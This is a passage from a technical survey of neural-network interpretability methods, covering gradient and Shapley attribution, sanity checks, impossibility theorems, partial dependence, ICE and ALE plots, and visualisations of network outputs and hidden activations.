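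One weakness of derivatives is that they depend on units, so Pizarroso and colleagues advise putting all inputs on the same scale first. Derivatives also varied widely among the 50 networks that de Oña and Garrido trained on bus surveys, which contradicts Pizarroso and colleagues' statement that any network that predicts accurately enough will have the same derivatives, however it was trained. Two curves can have nearly the same height everywhere but very different slopes. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to an output never changes it by more than 0.01, but changes its slope by up to 1.

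Kärkkäinen ranked inputs by average absolute derivative and compared the ranking with a brute-force search that trained networks on every subset of the inputs. For measurements of wheat seeds, the best of the 127 subsets consisted of the three highest-ranked inputs. For glass samples, one input ranked seventh out of nine, although it belonged both to the subset with the lowest error and to the one with the fewest misclassifications.

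### Saliency maps

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the same derivative to photographs. Their network had learned to sort 1.2 million images into 1,000 classes. To explain why it assigned an image to a class, they calculated the derivative of the class's score with respect to every pixel, dropped the signs, and kept the largest value among each pixel's colour channels. The resulting saliency map is brightest where a small change to a pixel would alter the score most. Computing the map takes a single pass of back-propagation.

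The maps were good enough to help locate objects. Simonyan and colleagues used them in a contest to draw boxes around objects and had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner had an error rate of 29.9%, but had trained on the positions of objects, while Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on class labels.

However, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) concludes that scoring a map by how well it matches the object can penalize a correct explanation. In the paper's example, a network might recognize a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, and an accurate map would then highlight the leaf.

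### Saturation and integrated gradients

A slope can be close to zero even when the input has had a large effect. Take a network with one input and the output σ(10x), where σ is the sigmoid. Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0.5 to almost 1. But the curve has flattened out by the time x reaches 1:

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
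| Slope | 2.5 | 1.97 | 1.05 | 0.07 | 0.0005 |

A saliency map at x = 1 would show this input as nearly irrelevant. This effect, called saturation, is common because a confident network often operates on the flat part of its curve.

Sundararajan and colleagues' solution, integrated gradients, adds up the slopes along the way. The user first chooses a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any information, such as a black image. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and averages the slope over the whole journey:

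IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. For σ(10x) with a baseline of 0, the integral is σ(10) − σ(0) = 0.49995, which matches the rise of about 0.5. In practice, programs approximate the integral by calculating the slope at 20 to 300 points.

With several inputs, the scores always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Integrated gradients also gives the same scores to any two networks that produce the same outputs for all inputs. Garson's formula can give such networks different scores, as it did for the two that both computed A + 2B.

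The scores depend on the baseline. For σ(10x) at x = 1, the score is about 1 with a baseline of −1 but 0.007 with a baseline of 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero, which would favour −1 here. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0 because xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0, even if the network recognized the object by its black parts.

### Shapley values

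Shapley values come from economics, where they divide a shared cost or gain among several participants. For a network, the calculation starts at the baseline and switches the inputs one at a time to their actual values, recording how much the output changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input.

The network worked through by hand has two inputs, so they can be switched from their baseline values in only two orders. With both inputs at a baseline of 0, the output is 0.378. It is 0.443 when only input 1 switches to 1, 0.545 when only input 2 switches to 0.5, and 0.750 when both switch.

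| Order | Credit to input 1 | Credit to input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 first | 0.443 − 0.378 = 0.065 | 0.750 − 0.443 = 0.307 |
| Input 2 first | 0.750 − 0.545 = 0.205 | 0.545 − 0.378 = 0.167 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.135 | 0.237 |

The two values add up to 0.372, the full difference from the baseline. Integrated gradients divides the same difference almost identically, into 0.126 and 0.246.

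The methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Shapley's method gives each input a credit of 0.5, because the output rises only when the last input switches from its baseline to its actual value, and either input can be last. Integrated gradients gives the full credit of 1 to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

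Integrated gradients was derived from a list of conditions that an attribution method ought to meet. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) confirms that such conditions single out integrated gradients, but only within certain classes of methods. Shapley's method also meets them if averaging over several paths is allowed, so meeting the conditions doesn't show which of the two methods is right about a given network.

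Calculating Shapley values exactly can take a lot of computation. The brain network's eleven inputs can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways, so programs such as the widely used SHAP estimate the values from samples. The method also has to evaluate the network on mixtures of the baseline and the actual input. For a brain scan, one mixture would combine the gradient of one voxel with the neighbours of another, even though a voxel's neighbours determine its gradient. No such voxel appeared in the training data, so the network's output for it may be meaningless.

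### Sanity checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. If a map explains a trained network, it should change when the learned weights are replaced.

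| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope for each pixel | Changed |
| GradCAM | Slopes for the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, but discards negative values on the way back | Hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Hardly changed |
| Integrated gradients | Average slope, times the difference from the baseline | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

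Maps from the methods that failed resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any network. People find such a map convincing because it outlines the object, but it would not help explain why a network made a mistake.

After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of layers, integrated gradients maps that ignored the signs of the scores still showed the outline of a bird. When they compared the signed scores, however, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers. The outline probably remained visible because the method multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the picture shows through whatever the slopes are.

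In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorize them with over 95% accuracy. Because the shuffled labels had no relation to the images, these networks could only guess on new images. The gradient maps changed substantially, but maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and those from integrated gradients still showed its shape.

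*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the task. In its modified test, each image contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, highlighting the relevant object in trained networks but not in random ones. When an image contains only one object, a good map and an edge detector may both outline it, so Adebayo and colleagues' test may have been too harsh on guided backpropagation. Passing their test is weak evidence in any case, because a method that turned the weights into random noise would also produce a different map for every network.

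### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some common uses of attribution scores have no guarantee of beating a coin toss. One such use is judging from the score for income whether a higher income would help someone who was refused a loan. The theorem applies to methods that are both complete and "linear". Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both conditions.

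For a function with one input, any complete method gives a score equal to the output minus its baseline value, which doesn't show whether increasing the input would raise or lower the output. For example, x and 3x − 2x² are both 0 at a baseline of x = 0 and both 1 at x = 1, so both get a score of 1. But increasing x to 1.1 raises the first function to 1.1 and lowers the second to 0.88.

The network worked through by hand behaves like the second function. Both methods gave input 1 a positive score of about 0.13, but raising that input above 1 lowers the output.

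The general theorem has three main conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around the case in question.
- At least some of the baseline lies outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The model could be any member of a class rich enough to include functions made of a few straight pieces, as most neural networks are.

Under these conditions, for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model in the class has both, because its behaviour far from the case can bring the score to that value. A user who sees only the score therefore can't rule out either "rises" or "falls", and the guaranteed rates of correctly recognizing each add up to at most 100%, which is no better than guessing.

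The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, for which the common methods are correct. It also doesn't apply to the plain gradient when the change is small enough, because the gradient doesn't depend on a distant baseline. But Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, under certain baselines, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time even for models as simple as axⁿ − x with a random value of a.

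These guarantees cover the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested the methods on models produced by ordinary training. They trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range, and recorded whether the output rose or fell and whether it changed noticeably. In almost every experiment, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted these changes about as well as random guessing. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some tabular data sets, but no method was much better than guessing on images. The image result may matter less in practice, because each input was a single pixel and users rarely ask about one pixel.

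Another possible defence of attribution is that dividing up the difference from a baseline can help explain why the bank refused this applicant and not a typical one, even if it doesn't show what the applicant should change. This is a fair reading of the definition, but users often infer more from the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's outcome.

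*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes scoring groups of inputs. It proves that attribution to separate inputs fails even for some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that attribution to groups can succeed. Groups might help with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, for example, because the pair can be credited with 1 without any debatable division of that credit between the inputs.

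Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and running the model many times. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a model's response to a 5% change in any of ten inputs over 90% of the time, without false alarms, provided the output never changes faster than the inputs. With a small network, Tzeng and colleagues' software classified a scan of almost 17 million voxels in at most nine seconds, and at that speed 20,000 runs take about a hundredth of a second. Tzeng and Ma had dismissed such methods as computationally demanding, and the computation does become a real obstacle with many more inputs, because the number of runs can grow exponentially.

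### Attribution for language models in 2025 and 2026

A language model's inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and an attribution method scores how much each token in the prompt contributed to the next token of the answer. A common test checks whether the model's answer becomes much less probable when the highest-scoring tokens are removed and stays almost as probable when only those tokens are kept.

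*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses both halves of this test, setting the removed tokens to zero, on models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which has eight billion weights. The second half, keeping only the highest-scoring tokens, is useful when a prompt is repetitive. If a film review gives its opinion in many different words, removing the highest-scoring tokens may barely change the answer even if the model relied on them, because the remaining words give the same opinion. Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens can still show that they were enough to produce the answer. The brain network's overlapping inputs caused the same difficulty.

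Long answers add another problem, because a model that reasons in writing also uses its own earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces influence from the prompt through those words to the conclusion. On Llama 3 and Qwen 3, this method scored better than direct attribution of the conclusion in all 40 comparisons on two sets of questions, with an average improvement of 11%. On mathematics problems, the average improvement was 16%. Direct attribution evidently missed some of the influence, but these scores do not show how much the new method still misses.

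*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) investigated why models failed on four realistic benchmarks. It attributed the model's preference for a wrong token to the tokens of the prompt and showed the scores as a heat map. For most failures on three of the benchmarks, the map showed a sign of what had gone wrong, such as the model giving too little weight to a crucial instruction. Errors in numerical reasoning often left no such sign. These results are encouraging for debugging, but they depend partly on judging whether a map looks informative, and Adebayo and colleagues showed how easily such judgments can mislead.

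Other recent work casts doubt on both attribution scores and the tests used to evaluate them. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) finds that existing methods give unstable results when someone rephrases the prompt or changes the text-generation settings. It also argues that gradients can miss a token's influence entirely, and adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method can do better on some removal tests because its altered prompts keep more of the original text. It proposes adjusting the attribution scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of text.

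Removing tokens can also produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, so the probability may drop because the prompt is strange. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection for images in 2017. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes it in a definition of faithfulness. Under that definition, an attribution must predict what happens when someone changes the input, and the changed input must be of a kind the model was trained on. The paper argues that gradients fail the first requirement, because they describe much smaller changes than people make, and that removal methods fail the second.

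### Attribution scores for the 2005 spam filter

Integrated gradients would have avoided several faults in Tzeng and Ma's scores. The baseline could be an email containing none of the 82 words. Each word in an actual email would then get a score for that email, positive if the word pushed the output towards spam and negative if it pushed the output away. The scores would take the outgoing weights into account, the flat parts of the sigmoids would not hide a word's effect, and there would be no need to divide by a mean.

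But a word missing from the email would always score 0, even if its absence was a good reason to suspect spam. SHAP, which uses ordinary training emails as its baseline, could give that word a large score. The two methods would enlarge different nodes in drawings of the same filter, even with both formulas applied correctly. A user would still have to check either drawing by deleting words and rerunning the filter.

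## Can the dependence of output on input be plotted without looking inside the network?

Deleting a word and rerunning a spam filter compares two values of one input. Trying many values and plotting the output gives a curve, which can show the output levelling off or reversing direction as the input rises. Anyone who can run the network can draw this curve without looking at the weights. The difficulty is choosing values for the other inputs, which every run also needs. The methods that ecologists, epidemiologists and statisticians had developed by 2001 differ mainly in how they set those values.

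### The profile method

Sovan Lek and other ecologists introduced the profile method in the 1990s. It draws the curve for one input as follows:

1. Choose evenly spaced values across the input's range, for example 12.
2. Set every other input to its lowest value and run the network at each of the 12 values.
3. Do the same with the other inputs at their first quartile (the value that a quarter of the cases fall below), then at their median, third quartile and highest value.
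4. At each of the 12 values, take the median of the five outputs, and join the medians into a curve.

This takes 60 runs per input, or 660 for the 11 inputs of Tzeng and Ma's brain network. Later researchers kept using the method. For example, *Regulation of Tetraspanin CD63 in Chronic Myeloid Leukemia (CML)* uses it to plot each gene.

Its weakness is that the other inputs all move up and down together, so it tries very few of the possible combinations. Suppose the output is x₁ × (x₂ − x₃), and x₂ and x₃ are both spread evenly between 0 and 1. At each of the five settings x₂ equals x₃, so the output is 0 whatever x₁ is, and the profile is flat. But when x₂ is 1 and x₃ is 0, the output equals x₁. Some of the settings are also unrealistic. The last one would give the spam filter an email in which every word except the one being studied appears at its highest frequency in the training emails.

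### Smoking, drinking and lung cancer

Plate, Bert and colleagues (2000), in *Visualizing the Function Computed by a Feedforward Neural Network*, sampled many combinations of inputs. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, describe the result as a scatterplot, for each input, of the network's predictions at the sampled points. Plate and colleagues demonstrated the method on a network that modelled how smoking and drinking affect the risk of lung cancer. The plots show each input's effect and where it departs from a straight line, and can help identify interactions, in which one input changes the effect of another. They work best when the inputs are continuous, there are few outputs and the function is fairly smooth.

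The method works for any predictive model, including a committee, which averages the predictions of many networks. A diagram of connections would be of little use for a committee, since each network has its own weights.

Committees had done well in the group's earlier research. In *A comparison between neural networks and other statistical techniques*, Plate, Band and colleagues used 9,562 complete records of cancer patients in British Columbia to predict 28 types of cancer from age and from tobacco and alcohol habits. Their best committee reduced the prediction error by 8.3%, compared with a baseline model that used only how common each cancer was. A regression that used just age and years of cigarette smoking reduced it by 7.1%. Ordinary networks with no protection against overfitting did worse than the baseline.

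To check whether the committee had missed complicated effects, the researchers invented six more outcomes with built-in thresholds and interactions. The networks detected these about as well as models that were already in the correct form, so the real data probably contained few such effects. This check matters when reading the plots because a curve shows what the network does, even if the network is wrong. A plot of one of the unprotected networks could have had sharp bends caused by overfitting and unrelated to cancer.

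### Partial dependence

The statistician Jerome Friedman took the other inputs' values straight from the data. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the partial dependence plot along with a method for building predictions from many small decision trees, but pointed out that it suits any black box, including neural networks. For input j, the height of the curve at the value x is:

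PDⱼ(x) = (1/N) × Σᵢ F(x, cᵢ)

F is the model's output, N is the number of cases, and cᵢ is the set of values that case i has for every input except j. The program gives every case the same value of input j, leaves the other inputs unchanged, runs the model on all the cases and averages the outputs. It then repeats this for the next value of j.

Take the small network worked by hand at the start, and suppose that input 2 is 0 in half the cases and 0.5 in the other half:

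| | Input 1 = 0 | Input 1 = 0.5 | Input 1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when input 2 = 0 | 0.378 | 0.474 | 0.443 |
| Output when input 2 = 0.5 | 0.545 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| Partial dependence on input 1 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The curve rises all the way, although the output falls in half the cases as input 1 goes from 0.5 to 1.

According to Friedman, if the model adds a function of the input to a function of all the others, or multiplies the two, the curve has the same shape for every case and the average describes that shape completely. Otherwise, the average is a useful summary only if the shape does not vary too much from case to case.

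He also plotted two inputs at a time. In a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, the prediction hardly depended on gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and each had more effect as the other increased. A curve for gallium alone could not have shown this. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs, and covering every pair of the spam filter's 82 words would take 3,321 plots.

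### Opposite effects that cancel

Averaging can make an input's effect disappear altogether. Suppose the output is x₁ × x₂, and x₂ is −1 in half the cases and +1 in the other half:

| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when x₂ = −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output when x₂ = +1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial dependence on x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The partial dependence plot is flat, as it would be for an input that had no effect on the output. Yet x₁ affects the output in every case, with a slope of −1 or +1. Friedman considered the plot complete for products such as this one, but it gives the right shape only up to a constant factor, which is 0 here because x₂ averages 0.

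Goldstein and colleagues solve this by leaving out the averaging. Their individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one curve per case, so this example would give two sets of lines crossing in an X. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the lines. Friedman had already suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen cases to see how much they varied, but in an ICE plot the individual curves are the main picture.

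Differences in shape are hard to see when the curves start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift them to start at the same point. They did this for a neural network with three hidden nodes that predicted tasters' scores for about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. On average, the predicted score rose with pH, but for many wines low in alcohol it fell at first and rose only at high pH. A dot on each curve marked the wine's real pH. There were no dots where those curves rose, so the network had no such wines to learn from and was extrapolating.

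A network may learn an interaction that does not exist in the wine. Goldstein and colleagues therefore hid the real plot among 19 others, made by training networks on simulated data without the interaction. A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The real plot was easy to confuse with one of the others, so the evidence that the effect of pH differs between wines was modest.

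The same test gave a clearer result for 156 patients in a depression trial, using a model built from decision trees. The average curve showed no difference between cognitive therapy and an antidepressant, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from 3 points in favour of one treatment to 3 points in favour of the other on a standard scale of symptoms. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from the drug for unmarried ones.

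ICE plots become hard to read with many cases. *VINE* (2019) points out that the curves overlap and can hide the interesting ones. ICE plots also share the other main weakness of partial dependence, which arises when inputs are correlated.

### Combinations that never occur

Suppose a network predicts a health risk from height and weight, and half the people in the data are children of about 110 cm and 20 kg. To find the partial dependence at 180 cm, the program sets everyone's height to 180 cm, leaves their weights unchanged, and averages the network's outputs. Half of those outputs are for people 180 cm tall who weigh about 20 kg, who could not exist. The training data included no one like them, so the network's outputs for them could be almost anything.

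Plate and colleagues' earlier cancer data had the same problem. People who had never smoked had a value of 0 for years of smoking, so raising only their cigarettes per day to 20 would create a person who smokes a pack a day but has smoked for 0 years.

In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) generated 200 cases in which two inputs were nearly equal, with a true response of x₁ + x₂² plus noise, and trained a network with ten hidden nodes on them. He repeated this 50 times with new data. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful, because the curves also use predictions for unrealistic cases, where the networks were unreliable.

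One remedy is to average only over cases whose actual height is about 180 cm. This avoids impossible combinations of height and weight, but it mixes the effects of the two inputs because tall people are also heavier. In Apley's example, the curve for x₁ would be close to x₁ + x₁², which includes the effect of x₂.

### Accumulated local effects

Apley's own solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), measures small changes and adds them up. The program divides the input's range into intervals with about the same number of cases in each. For each case in an interval, it calculates the output with the input at the interval's upper edge, then at its lower edge, and takes the difference. It averages the differences within each interval and adds up the averages from left to right:

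ALEⱼ(x) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) × Σᵢ [F(zₖ, cᵢ) − F(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

The first sum runs over the intervals up to the one containing x, and the second over the nₖ cases in interval k, whose edges are zₖ₋₁ and zₖ. The constant centres the curve on zero.

A child's height of 110 cm might now be varied from 105 to 115 cm, but never to 180 cm. Taking differences also cancels the other inputs' own effects. For x₁ + x₂², each difference is (zₖ + x₂²) − (zₖ₋₁ + x₂²) = zₖ − zₖ₋₁, so the curve for x₁ is correctly a straight line. In all 50 of Apley's trials, the ALE curves were close to the true curves.

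ALE plots are also faster to calculate than partial dependence plots, because each case needs only two runs of the model, however many intervals there are. For a tree-based model of income trained on data from 30,162 people, an ALE plot for one input took about 9 seconds and a partial dependence plot about 9 minutes. The two plots were nearly identical for that model, so correlated inputs do not always distort partial dependence.

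Effects can still cancel in ALE. If the output is x₁ × x₂ and x₂ is equally often −1 and +1, the differences in each interval average to 0, so the curve is as flat as before.

Strong correlation also limits how an ALE curve can be interpreted. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, point out that the curve is valid only within each interval. The part near 110 cm comes from children and the part near 180 cm from adults, so the whole curve does not show how the output would change for one person who grew taller at the same weight.

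Apley gives an example in which the ALE curve bends even though the output is a straight line in x₁ for any fixed x₂. The output is x₁ × x₂, and the two inputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The ALE curve for x₁ is then ρ(x₁² − 1). With a correlation of 0.9, it falls from 2.7 at x₁ = −2 to −0.9 at 0 and rises back to 2.7 at 2. The partial dependence is 0 everywhere, and Apley doubts that either curve means much without a plot of both inputs together.

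ALE cannot separate the effects of redundant inputs in the data either. If two inputs are always equal, networks that compute 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same outputs for every real case, but their ALE curves for x₁ have slopes of 2, 0 and 1, each correct for its own network.

### Innocent plots of a discriminatory model

The impossible combinations can also be used to mislead people on purpose. Xin and colleagues showed that a model can be altered so that its partial dependence plots hide how differently it treats people by age or race. Their altered models kept almost all of the original predictions for real people. The predictions changed mainly for unrealistic combinations, which affect the plot but which an insurer or a court would rarely see.

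They tested this on three sets of data:

| Data | Prediction | Plots after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| About 100,000 French car-insurance records | Number of claims | Nearly flat for driver's age and vehicle value |
| Nearly 6,000 offenders screened in Florida | Reoffending within two years | Nearly flat for age and race |
| Simulated cases with six inputs | Sum of the first five inputs | Much flatter for an input that mattered, rising for one that did not |

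In the insurance data, a driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with how long the driver had held a licence, so many combinations of the two were unrealistic. The method also worked with much weaker correlations. In the simulated data, every pair of inputs had a correlation of only 0.3, which is hard to see in a scatterplot, and the altered model still kept about 92% of the original predictions.

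The result matters in practice because guidelines for American insurance regulators call for insurers that use tree-based models to submit plots of how each input relates to the prediction. Xin and colleagues assume that the regulator can examine the data but not the model's code. An insurer would have to deceive the regulator deliberately, and the researchers do not claim that any insurer has done so.

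They advise against using partial dependence plots to show that a model is fair. They also recommend several precautions:

- Add the ICE curves to the plot.
- Check the correlations between inputs before interpreting it.
- Compare the model with a simpler one that people can read directly, and use the simpler one if it predicts about as well.
- Use the black box only to find useful inputs for a readable model.

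The first precaution, plotting ICE curves, offers limited protection. In the Florida data, the alteration was clearly visible only when all the curves were plotted. It was much less visible in the curves for the 10th and 90th percentiles, and Xin and colleagues think a more careful alteration might be harder to see. With 100,000 insurance records, a plot of every curve could be a solid block of colour. ALE should be harder to manipulate in this way because it mostly avoids unrealistic combinations, but Xin and colleagues list it as an alternative and don't report testing it on their altered models.

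### Choosing between the curves

Recent reviews recommend combining methods. In *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026) advise engineers to first check that the overall trends make physical sense, then use curves and attribution scores for individual cases, such as a design that fails. They add that standard methods still handle highly correlated inputs badly.

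*Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024) adapts ICE, partial dependence and ALE to models that predict how long patients survive. The paper includes a simulation of 3,000 patients whose treatment helped at first and later did harm. ICE curves showed this reversal for a model made of decision trees, but not for a standard regression model, which had failed to learn it. Comparing curves from several models is therefore a useful check, though the models can all be wrong in the same way.

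For a network with correlated inputs, it would be sensible to combine an ALE curve, which shows the average effect, with ICE curves, which show how the effect varies between cases. A dot on each ICE curve would mark that case's real input value.

### Curves and network diagrams

A curve shows the shape of the dependence but not the connections that produce it. In the exclusive-or network, as input 1 goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0.03 to 0.96 if input 2 is 0 and falls from 0.96 to 0.03 if input 2 is 1. Two ICE curves make this obvious, while a reader of the bond diagram has to work it out from the weights. But only the diagram shows that the output falls because the AND node turns on and cancels the OR node.

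Another network could compute exclusive-or with one hidden node for "input 1 but not input 2" and another for "input 2 but not input 1". If its outputs were the same, its curves would be too. This helps someone who wants to know whether a higher income would raise a credit score, since the answer should not depend on how the network arranges its hidden nodes, but it doesn't help someone who, like Tzeng and Ma, wants to know which hidden nodes to remove.

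Curves could also have helped reveal the slices missing from the brain network's training data. ICE curves of the output against z, with a dot at each painted voxel's real position, would have had no dots at high z. They would also have shown the network's output there even when it was close to 0 or 1, values that the parallel-coordinates plot did not highlight. But moving a voxel to the top of the head while keeping its brightness and neighbours may create a combination that no scan contains. The user would still have had to check the network's results on real voxels from the top of the head to find out whether they were right.

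## What can be drawn when a network has too many connections to show?

A response curve can be drawn without showing any connections, but a user who wants to see inside a large network has to choose which connections to draw. Tzeng and Ma's brain network has 240, counting those to the output, and their spam filter has 8,300. The largest open language models of 2026 have about a trillion weights. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, so each pixel would have to represent about 120,000 weights. Hiding the weak connections would not help much, because removing 99.9% of a trillion would still leave a billion.

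Some researchers drew the data instead of the connections, with one dot for each case. Others kept the layers and connections but merged similar nodes, or let the user choose a few things to display.

### A corner for each class

In *Coloring black boxes*, first presented at a conference in 2003, Duch (2018) drew only a network's outputs. His method is for networks that sort cases into classes and have one output between 0 and 1 for each class. With K classes, the picture is a regular polygon with K corners. Each case is a dot whose symbol shows the case's true class.

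Each output pulls the dot from the centre of the polygon towards the corner for its class. If S is the centre, Vⱼ is the corner for class j and oⱼ is the output for that class, then:

position = S + o₁(V₁ − S) + o₂(V₂ − S) + … + oₖ(Vₖ − S)

With three classes, the polygon is a triangle:

| Outputs for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Position of the dot |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Corner 1 |
| 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 80% of the way from the centre to corner 1 |
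| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Halfway between corners 1 and 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Outside the triangle, beyond the side between corners 1 and 2 |
| 0, 0, 0 or 1, 1, 1 | Centre |

One drawback of the method, shown in the last row, is that a case the network assigns to no class lands in the same place as one it assigns to every class. More classes create more of these overlaps. On a square, a case with outputs of 0.5 for two opposite corners also lands in the centre, but if those two classes had neighbouring corners, it would land on the side between them. The picture therefore depends partly on the order of the classes around the polygon.

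Duch tried the method on 178 Italian wines from three grape varieties. The networks had to identify the variety from 13 measurements, such as alcohol content and hue. With three hidden nodes, the network has 48 connections, which is few enough to draw. The triangle would be just as readable for a network with millions of connections.

After ten rounds of training, the best of 20 networks misclassified 5 wines and the worst misclassified 71. In the worst network's triangle, the dots for one variety were already clustered at its corner, while those for the other two lay near the centre and beyond one side. The network gave high outputs for both of those varieties at once, which the error count alone would not have shown.

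Duch compared two networks that made no errors on the training wines after 30 rounds. Nearly all the dots in both triangles were at the correct corners, but the second network did significantly worse on new wines. A few of its training wines lay apart from their clusters, and it misclassified new wines that resembled them. Duch doesn't give the error counts for the new wines, so the size of the difference is unclear.

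### Overconfident outputs

A dot exactly at a corner looks reassuring, but large weights can put it there even when the case is a close call. Suppose an output is f(wx), where f is the sigmoid, w is a weight and x measures how far a case lies from the border between two classes:

| | x = −0.3 | x = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Output with a weight of 2 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Output with a weight of 20 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

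The two cases are equally similar in both rows, but with the larger weight their outputs are at opposite extremes. Duch calls a network with such outputs overconfident. He points out that ten errors with outputs close to 1 are much worse than ten errors in which the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one, although both networks have the same accuracy.

To find such sharp borders, he added a little random noise to each wine's measurements and plotted the altered wines too. In a network whose weights could grow large, the training wines fell in the three corners, but 5% noise scattered some of the altered wines along the lines between the corners and the centre. The network gave no high output for those wines, although they were nearly identical to wines it had classified with complete confidence. In a network with 30 hidden nodes, which was too complex for so few wines,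 2% noise was enough to produce the same lines.

Duch then trained networks with regularization, which penalizes large weights. As he increased the penalty, the training wines spread out around their corners, and almost all the altered wines stayed close to the correct corners. He considered these outputs more realistic because some wines of one variety resemble those of another. A very large penalty would cause errors, so the triangle can help a user choose a suitable penalty.

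Noise also revealed a difference between two networks that each made one error on the training wines. One network was more likely to confuse the second and third varieties, and the other was more likely to confuse the first and second. If one of those mistakes is worse, the user has a reason to prefer the network less likely to make it.

In a larger test, a network with 36 inputs sorted satellite images into five types of soil. Duch made 100 noisy copies of one case of each type. For three types, all the copies stayed in the right cluster, but for the other two, many landed near the centre and some landed in the middle of a wrong cluster. This shows that some cases were fragile, but one case per type is too few to show how common they are.

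Tzeng and Ma's displays of uncertainty highlight only middling outputs. The noise test partly makes up for this because it can reveal a case with an output near 1 that a tiny change would move to another class. It still misses mistakes that survive small changes, such as a wrong classification throughout a large region with no training data.

The polygon also does not show the inputs. A user can see an altered wine drift towards the wrong corner, but cannot tell whether its alcohol content or its hue was responsible, because the noise changes all 13 measurements at once. Adding noise to one measurement at a time would show which one was responsible, but would require 13 pictures.

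Duch (2004), in *Visualization of hidden node activity in neural networks*, applied the same approach to hidden nodes. He projected each case onto a lattice made from the corners of a hypercube, where each corner stands for one combination of nodes, with each node being either fully on or fully off. This soon becomes difficult because the number of combinations doubles with every added node. Three nodes have 8, and the 20 hidden nodes of the brain network have more than a million.

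### Maps of hidden activations

By 2016, researchers had methods that could place points with hundreds of coordinates on a flat page without reserving a position for every combination. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used one of these methods, t-SNE, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016). It is designed to keep close neighbours in the original coordinates close together on the page.

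Their simpler network had four hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each, and about 6.1 million connections when its inputs were small colour images. To map a layer, they ran 2,000 test images through the network and recorded the layer's 1,000 activations for each image. They treated these activations as the image's coordinates, used t-SNE to place the images on the page as dots, and coloured each dot by the image's true class.

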